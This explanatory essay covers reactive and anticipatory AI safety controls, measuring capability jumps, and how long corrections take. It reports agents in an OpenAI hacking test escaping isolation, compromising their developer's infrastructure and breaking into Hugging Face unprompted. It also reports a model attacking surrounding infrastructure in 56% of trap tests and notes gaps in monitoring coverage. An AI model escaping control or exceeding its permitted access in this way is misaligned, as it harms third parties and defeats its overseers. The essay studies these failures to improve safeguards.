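# Reactive safety controls and sudden jumps in AI capability

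## What reactive safety controls are and where they are used

A reactive scheme is a rule that changes a safety measure only after someone observes a violation, meaning a measured breach of a stated safety limit. An anticipatory scheme changes the measure before any violation, in response to a forecast or an early sign. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that regulate them use both. Reactive schemes work less well when a model's abilities grow much more between two checks than the people who set the safeguard assumed.

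In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running an internal test of how well agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could hack. It had lowered some safeguards so that the test would show what the agents could do. The agents got past the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

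*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's monitoring at the time concentrated on the workloads the company considered riskiest and left out some runs in which models could use tools. The model that escaped was running without monitoring. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what that model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). So the company had a working safeguard, but had decided where to apply it with a weaker model in mind.

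After the incident, OpenAI stopped the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and widened its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the monitoring covered most internal and external uses by November.

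### The parts of a control loop

Engineers would describe a reactive safety control as a control loop. Such a loop has a limit (for example, agents stay inside the test environment), a measurement that shows whether the limit holds, and a rule for what to do when it doesn't. The rule adjusts a safeguard, such as a penalty, a monitor's strictness, a user's access, or a pause. The response delay is the time from a violation until the correction takes effect.

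The delay in a reactive control is easy to underestimate because the most quoted part is usually the shortest. In the system OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The target is to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this excludes the time before someone gives the instruction. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs for weeks before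 the July breach, a delay that a faster shutdown would not have shortened.

Feedback control makes corrections based on measured results. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature and switches the heating on when it drops too far below the target. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, points out an unavoidable drawback: an error has to appear before the controller can act on it. Feedforward control makes corrections based on a measured or predicted cause, before its effect appears. A heating system with an outdoor sensor could turn itself up when the weather turned colder, while the room was still warm. Feedforward could in principle avoid error altogether, but that would require knowing every cause that matters and how strongly each one acts, which isn't possible in practice.

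Feedback needs much less knowledge. The textbook slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* list among its main advantages that it corrects deviations whatever their source and works without a mathematical model of the process. This is important for AI because developers often cannot say in advance what a new system will be able to do.

### Four places where the loop appears

The table gives the loop in each of four settings. The intervals are rough orders of magnitude.

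| Setting | What people measure | What they adjust | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Share of outputs that break a constraint | Weight of the penalty for breaking it | Every training update or every few: seconds to minutes |
| After release | Flagged requests and actions | Strictness of monitors, users' access | Minutes to an hour for stopping one task; days to months for new settings |
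| Company policy | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | Safeguards the company requires before it continues or releases | With each major model; the policy itself, every few years |
| Law | Incidents, audits, government evaluations | Legal duties and penalties | Years |

In training, the adjustable weight is often a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how heavily breaking a constraint counts against the model's other objectives. The number rises when violations exceed the allowed rate and falls when they drop below it. This is by far the fastest of the four loops because no person has to intervene.

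Once a model is public, automatic controls respond to its behavior, and staff adjust those controls more slowly. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, the model it was preparing for release in September 2026, include classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorized. Staff decide how strict the classifiers should be and who gets access to what. The model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and at first only a small group of testers gets the advanced hacking functions. OpenAI expects the initial settings to cause more friction than it wants and plans to recalibrate them.

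Company policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the protections.

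The test-and-respond part of that loop took weeks. The policy framework around it changes much more slowly. Most of it dates from December 2023, and Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026 because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

Law responds even more slowly. OpenAI recommends that governments set agreed safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. This is a feedback loop in which legislatures make the corrections. The delay between a change in the regulated activity and the matching change in the rules is called regulatory lag. Economists have long disagreed about whether lawmakers should act early or wait for evidence.

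### Time lags between the levels

These loops are layered. In *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson describes a hierarchy in which legislatures and agencies constrain companies, managers constrain projects, and projects constrain the people and machines that do the work, while reports travel back up. Delays occur in both directions. She notes that standards can take years to write or change, so they can fall behind current technology and practice.

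Parts of one level can also change at different speeds. In Leveson's example from 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters' new jam-resistant radios could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. No message from the helicopters could have corrected the mistake in time, so the problem had to be fixed beforehand. The fighter pilots also had an older type of radio, and an order to use it would have restored contact. They already had such orders for other kinds of friendly aircraft.

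To deal with lag, she usually recommends delegating responsibility to lower levels, which get information sooner. When technology changes quickly, those levels may have to add to or modify the rules from above. Where even the lowest level gets feedback too late, she recommends feedforward or temporary restrictions like the radio order.

For AI, delegation mostly means relying on the developer. Leveson thinks it much better for company management to take responsibility, since it directly controls the design, but government has to step in where companies are unwilling or unable. A 2026 essay that borrows her book's title, *Engineering a Safer World*, uses the term "regulatory lag dilemma" for the problem that government, the fallback when a company fails, reacts far more slowly. The essay also divides a controller's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, each of which can fail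 separately. A company that relies on logs can't sense what an agent is doing if the agent can falsify them. A regulator may receive good information but have too few analysts to interpret it. A capable agent, unlike most machinery, might also interfere with its own safety controls, and in July OpenAI's agents compromised infrastructure belonging to the people testing them.

### The gap between capability and safeguards

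What all these loops are trying to contain is a difference between two moving quantities. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems in a given deployment can consequentially do at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. No common scale exists for the two, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as shorthand. They would rather assess each kind of failure separately, because an average can hide one badly protected route.

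Safeguards can still be adequate as the gap widens if they have enough safety margin, which is the distance between the level that triggers action and the level at which harm becomes possible. A gap that stays constant may have been unsafe all along.

Suppose hacking ability could be measured on a scale, that it rises one point a month, and that a company raises its safeguards to match every month. The gap between ability and safeguards never gets much above one point, so a two-point margin covers it. If a new model then scores six points above the last one, the gap is six points from the day the model starts running until a correction takes effect, even though the company's procedures are as good as they were the month before. This is a capability jump, a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted for the same period. Very fast growth is not a jump if the trend already implied it,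 because people could have set a large enough margin in advance.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that control lags when consequential changes to a system come faster than people can assess them and respond. This lag need not cause harm, because a developer can hold a change back until the response is ready. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects more of these delays. He told Axios that progress on alignment and safety would probably set the pace from now on (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

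### Integral action and saturation

Integral action sets a controller's correction according to the running sum of past errors, whereas some controllers respond only to the current error. In a training run that allows violations in 1% of outputs, for example, the penalty rises a little at each update while the measured rate is above 1%, and stops changing once the rate reaches 1%. The designer does not need to know the right penalty in advance. Even a small excess cannot persist forever if the penalty has room to rise, because the excess keeps adding to the sum. Integral action is widely used in industry. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of regulatory controllers used PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control.

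Every safeguard has a lowest and a highest setting, and a control that has reached either one is saturated. Once a company has paused a model, it cannot tighten that control any further, and a penalty weight normally cannot fall below zero, however well the model behaves. New measurements can no longer move a saturated control further in the same direction. If the controller keeps summing errors anyway, it will make its next correct move late, a fault that engineers call windup. The lower limit probably deserves more attention than it gets, because after a long quiet period a reactive scheme may well have relaxed its penalty to zero and its monitors to their loosest setting, and a jump in capability can come at that point.

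### Reacting and anticipating

Reactive controls have the advantage of relying on evidence. They tighten after someone has measured a breach, so the people they restrict can see why. This matters because the restrictions are burdensome. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the compute used to run a trained model), and says the new security standards brought great cost and delay to its research. It also warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defense. A scheme that imposed these burdens after every forecast of danger would often do so unnecessarily.

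However, a reactive scheme allows the first harm to happen. This is tolerable when the harm is a chilly room, but much less so when it is a break-in at another company.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the alternative, which is to restrict a model based on its abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the July incident. By September 1, further tests had confirmed that it had these abilities. Nobody can know whether the pause prevented any harm. OpenAI later set traps to test whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in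 56% of tests, while Astra, after additional alignment training, never did. A threshold based on ability restricts the more capable model regardless of how it behaves in such tests.

Before the July breach, OpenAI put its monitoring where it predicted the risk would be, but the prediction was wrong. It also responded too slowly to the warning signs it had. Better forecasting might have prevented the break-in, and so might a faster response.

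Most real schemes combine reactive and preventive controls, and it can be hard to tell how much each part contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The company's own announcement gives both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons. OpenAI's training guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and also cover how to investigate a model's misbehavior after it happens.

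## Measuring capability jumps and forecasting them

OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped in July 2026, but that doesn't prove there was a capability jump. The company might simply have lost track of steady progress. To tell the two apart, an analyst fits a line to earlier record scores, subtracts the progress expected since the last record, and converts what is left into time:

J = (S_new − S_old − r·Δt) / r = (S_new − S_old) / r − Δt

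Here S_new and S_old are the new and previous records, r is the normal rate of progress, and Δt is the time between the records. The second form shows that J is the time the gain would normally have taken minus the time it took. If J is three months, the model has abilities that the trend placed three months in the future, and a safeguard scheduled by that trend will be three months late.

### A worked example

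Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, so that analysts can still compare models after older tests become too easy. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which launched on September 3 (Latent.Space, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), held the record with a score of 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out 67 days later, on November 9 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). At the usual rate of 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about 130 days, so Fable 5.2 was about two months ahead of the trend.

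That assumes Astra was on the trend, and it probably wasn't. Epoch scored Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, at 161. From there the trend reaches about 167 by November, which puts Fable 5.2 six months ahead. Fable 5 looks like a fair starting point, because the trend from Gemini 3 Pro (154 in November 2025) predicts about 162 for June.

| Starting point | Assumed trend | Expected on November 9 | Fable 5.2 ahead by |
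|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 14 points a year | 171.6 | 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5, 161 | 14 points a year | 166.9 | 6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 28 points a year | 174.1 | 0 |

In the last row, where progress is assumed to have doubled in speed, the jump disappears. Anyone who reports a jump should therefore give the starting point and the trend along with the number of months.

The scores are also uncertain, with Epoch AI giving Fable 5 an interval from 158 to 169, a range equal to more than nine months of normal progress. The interval overstates the difficulty of comparing two models, since some errors affect both scores in the same way. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that lets Epoch compare models directly. Epoch gives Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability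 of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change of method moved scores by about one point on average, or nearly a month of progress. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points to another weakness, the treatment of perfect scores. Bogaart and colleagues themselves call Fable 5.2's score just one data point.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured past technological advances the same way, by how many years of progress at the previous rate each represented. It found ten events that clearly put some measure a century or more ahead of its trend, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain discontinuities. The researchers looked for abrupt cases, so these counts don't show how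 often jumps occur in a typical technology. Their scale is also far too coarse for AI safety. A six-month jump would hardly register on it, but could make a company that revises its safeguards twice a year miss a whole revision.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A general index can hide a jump in one dangerous ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking skill, and gave it only to selected organizations. Skeptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates skill at finding software flaws from skill at exploiting known ones.

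For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an overlapping interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch found two understandable reasons why some people had concluded that the two models were about equal. Some testers had used an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through development) that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners got a much stronger version. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, meaning both models scored close to the maximum. The difference became visible once harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out. A reactive scheme that relied on the older tests could have missed the jump.

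No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws, so Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. The startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. It thought the model's advantage was probably in ranking flaws by severity and raising fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers a lot of time.

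### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks to establish how long each one takes. The model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

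Time horizons have grown exponentially, so the trend is expressed as a doubling time. METR (2026) estimated it at about 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

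For an exponential measure with doubling time D, the size of a jump is

J = D · log₂(h_new / h_old) − Δt

where h_new and h_old are the new and old horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with about twelve, a gain of 1.26 doublings. With a doubling time of 131 days, it was about three months ahead of trend. With 89 days it was about one month ahead, and with 196 days more than five.

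The horizon was even less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Measured against the 131-day trend, the low end is two months behind schedule and the high end is more than thirteen months ahead. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. Understanding AI quotes METR researcher David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

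Errors that affect every model equally matter less for jumps than for the horizons themselves, because if both horizons in the formula are wrong by the same factor, the factor cancels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

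A bigger problem is that the time-horizon scale is distorted. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that crosses the 2-to-30-minute range will seem to jump even if its underlying ability has improved at the usual pace.

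It is also unclear how far these gains carry over to ordinary work. Most of METR's earlier tasks had answers that a computer could check. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models that top Epoch's index on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those reported inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. These objections matter less for hacking than for some other dangers, because it is easy to check whether an exploit works.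 In that respect, hacking is much more like METR's coding tasks than like choosing a research direction.

### A single jump or a faster trend

A model can be ahead of the old trend because of a one-time gain or because progress has permanently sped up. After a one-time gain, a company can update its safeguards once and return to its old schedule of checks. If progress has sped up, the same schedule will leave a wider gap between capabilities and safeguards every time.

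Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. This was around the time that companies turned to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

The more recent data are harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's own version of the index. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. METR also made a broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast, for which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because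 Anthropic redacted it (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thinks Mythos was no break in the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a kind of break. With so few models, several of these descriptions will fit. It seems prudent to plan for a faster trend until a few more releases settle the question, since a company that wrongly assumes a one-time jump will be late with its safety controls again.

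### How smooth progress produces sudden changes

Researchers have argued for years about whether abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got almost no sums right, and accuracy rose sharply from that size.

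In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the sharpness often came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so a model can get steadily better at individual digits while its score stays near zero. When they gave partial credit, the curves became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and a similarly strict one for multiple choice.

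Later work supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their training loss (their average error in predicting text) fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. Schaeffer and other colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would start to succeed at it without that extra training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

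Partial credit is often irrelevant to safety. Someone who wants to break into a network, for example, needs the whole attack to work. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the attempt, the chance of success is pⁿ. For a 50-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of success from 8% to 61%.

Suppose the error rate per step starts at 5% and halves every four months. The chance of completing all 50 steps rises from 8% to 28%, then 53%, then 73%. The underlying progress is steady, but a company that tests every eight months will see 8% on one test and 53% on the next, and will reasonably think something has changed. A test of single steps would have shown reliability rising from 95% to 98.75% over the same period, which would cause little alarm.

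Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can notice mistakes and go back. Their failures also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Independent steps with the same reliability would have produced mixed results on nearly every task.

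Still, tests of Mythos Preview fit the general pattern. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on single hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. A scheme triggered by a completed attack would not have been activated before that model, but tracking the average number of steps completed would have given some warning.

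### Better tools, more compute and better tests

A score depends on the model, the tools around it, the computing power spent and the test. A change in any of the last three can look like a jump in the model's capability.

When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, for example, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is nearly three months of apparent progress. The estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which also made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also changed the software it uses to run its agents. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the same tasks under the new software, but the effect on most models' horizons was small compared with that of the new tasks.

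In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements that developers add after the main training, such as tool use and better prompting. Most of them raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. People may find such improvements long after a model's release. Epoch had an open-weight model, which anyone can download, build attacks on browsers. The model broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, but not into Chrome. Bogaart and colleagues warn that better prompting alone might enable it to break into Chrome too.

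Extra inference compute can allow more attempts. A model with an 8% chance of completing a 50-step task has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Raising its reliability per step to 99% would give it a similar chance in a single try. Where failed attempts do little harm and success is easy to recognize, a larger budget can substitute for a better model. For this reason, when Epoch used AISI's attack simulations for its cybersecurity index, it included only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens, except those of one old model, which had a much lower limit but stopped improving well before reaching it.

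The best way to separate these causes is to run the old and new models in both the old and new setups. The new model's advantage in the old setup measures the gain from the model, and the old model's improvement in the new setup measures the gain from tools and compute. The new model in the new setup often scores higher than the two gains combined would predict, because it can use tools that the old model couldn't. All four runs need the same tasks and scoring, and none of the scores should be near the maximum.

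A reactive scheme needs this information because some causes come without an event that would prompt a new test. A company can test a new model before its release date, but better tools and larger budgets can make a model more dangerous while it is already in use.

### How accurate forecasts have been

An anticipatory scheme depends on forecasting the next jump. The simplest forecasts use scaling laws, fitted curves that relate performance to the size of a model or the compute used to train it. These curves predict training loss well but are much less dependable for performance on particular tasks.

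In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated benchmark performance across a tenfold increase in training compute. The forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score over a large group of difficult tasks, but by 18 points for individual tasks. The larger error is a problem for safety because a dangerous ability is much more like a single task than an average of many.

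More careful methods can do better over a known range. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues trained a series of small models, used them to predict a larger model's loss on each task, then converted that loss into accuracy. On four multiple-choice tasks, their predictions were within 2 points of the actual accuracy of two much larger models, using about 1% of the compute needed to train those models. Their average error on four other tasks was 6.9 points. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviewed published results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

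Outsiders usually can't train a series of models, so Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied about 100 existing public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that some apparently emergent abilities followed smooth curves when plotted against those factors. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests.

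In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues used a related approach to predict that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the start of 2026. The leading model at that time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 81%, so the forecast was somewhat too high but quite good for nearly a year ahead. All these methods assume that new models will relate to the underlying measure as the old ones did. That assumption may fail when developers discover a new way of training.

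Forecasting rare behavior is a different problem, because a test may contain no example of it. If 1,000 prompts produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean thousands of violations in a few million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt, even when the model didn't give one. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added prompts, which let them forecast risks at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. A company could use this method to predict problems that will appear once millions of people use a model, but not problems in its next model, whose probabilities may be quite different.

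Human forecasts have erred in both directions, though the best-documented errors were underestimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute later found that, across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

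Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The time horizon of a work week in METR's November update is at the top of her range if a work week means 40 hours, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

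There have also been false alarms. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding reasonably strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. A company that had prepared for the eight-hour scenario would have borne the burden of its extra safeguards for months without benefit.

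Studies usually report average errors, but the rate of false alarms also depends on where a scheme sets its trigger. Suppose a company tightens its safeguards whenever it forecasts that the next model will score above some danger level, and that its forecast errors follow a bell curve with Owen's average of 6 points. A model that will really score 5 points below the level triggers a false alarm about 25% of the time, and the company misses a model 5 points above it equally often. If it lowers the trigger until it misses only 5% of such models, the false-alarm rate rises to about 63%. With an average error of 18 points, as Owen found for single tasks, the company would do only slightly better than a coin toss at the original trigger, with both error rates at about 41%.

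## Working out whether a correction can arrive in time

A company can calculate how far capability will get ahead of its safeguards before a correction takes effect, even though nobody can reliably forecast the next jump. It needs to know its response delay, a growth rate and an upper guess for the size of a jump. It also has to judge whether the problem will grow by itself while people prepare the correction, because if it does, a late correction may never work.

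### The delay budget

The response delay is easiest to estimate stage by stage. The times in this table are invented. They add up to 13 weeks, or three months, which is the delay used in the later examples.

| Stage | The stage ends when | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff know about the breach | 1 week |
| Diagnosis | They know its cause and how serious it is | 4 weeks |
| Decision | Someone with authority orders a correction | 1 week |
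| Building | The new safeguard passes its own tests | 5 weeks |
| Taking effect | The safeguard covers every system that needs it | 2 weeks |

Detection can be slow even at a company that runs tests every day, because some failures are rare. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks and the company checks 1,000 tasks a day, it will wait ten days on average for the first example. It needs 30 days of checking for a 95% chance of seeing one.

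The evidence also has to reach someone who understands it. OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before its agents broke out in July 2026. Outsiders are in a worse position. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include unreleased models, so a regulator who tested only public models would have noticed it later. Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

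Diagnosis can take longer than the time given in the table. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic into whether progress had sped up and why. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data.

Where a policy sets a numerical threshold, people can also disagree about whether a model has reached it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as large but still less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company called it plausible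 that the overall factor was above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't affect the risk, but it can determine whether a rule applies.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date, and five days after that Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the delay probably did little harm, but 16 weeks is longer than the entire budget in the table.

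How quickly a finished safeguard takes effect depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts its model can switch on a new filter for all users at once. It can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and some of those copies will never get the correction.

A company can shorten the delay by building a safeguard before it needs one and leaving it switched off, which in the example cuts the delay from 13 weeks to 8. It can also impose a crude restriction as soon as it detects a breach, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the July incident. The restriction then has to stay in place until the lasting correction is ready, which in the example would take about three months, compared with two weeks for OpenAI's pause.

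### The margin a scheme needs

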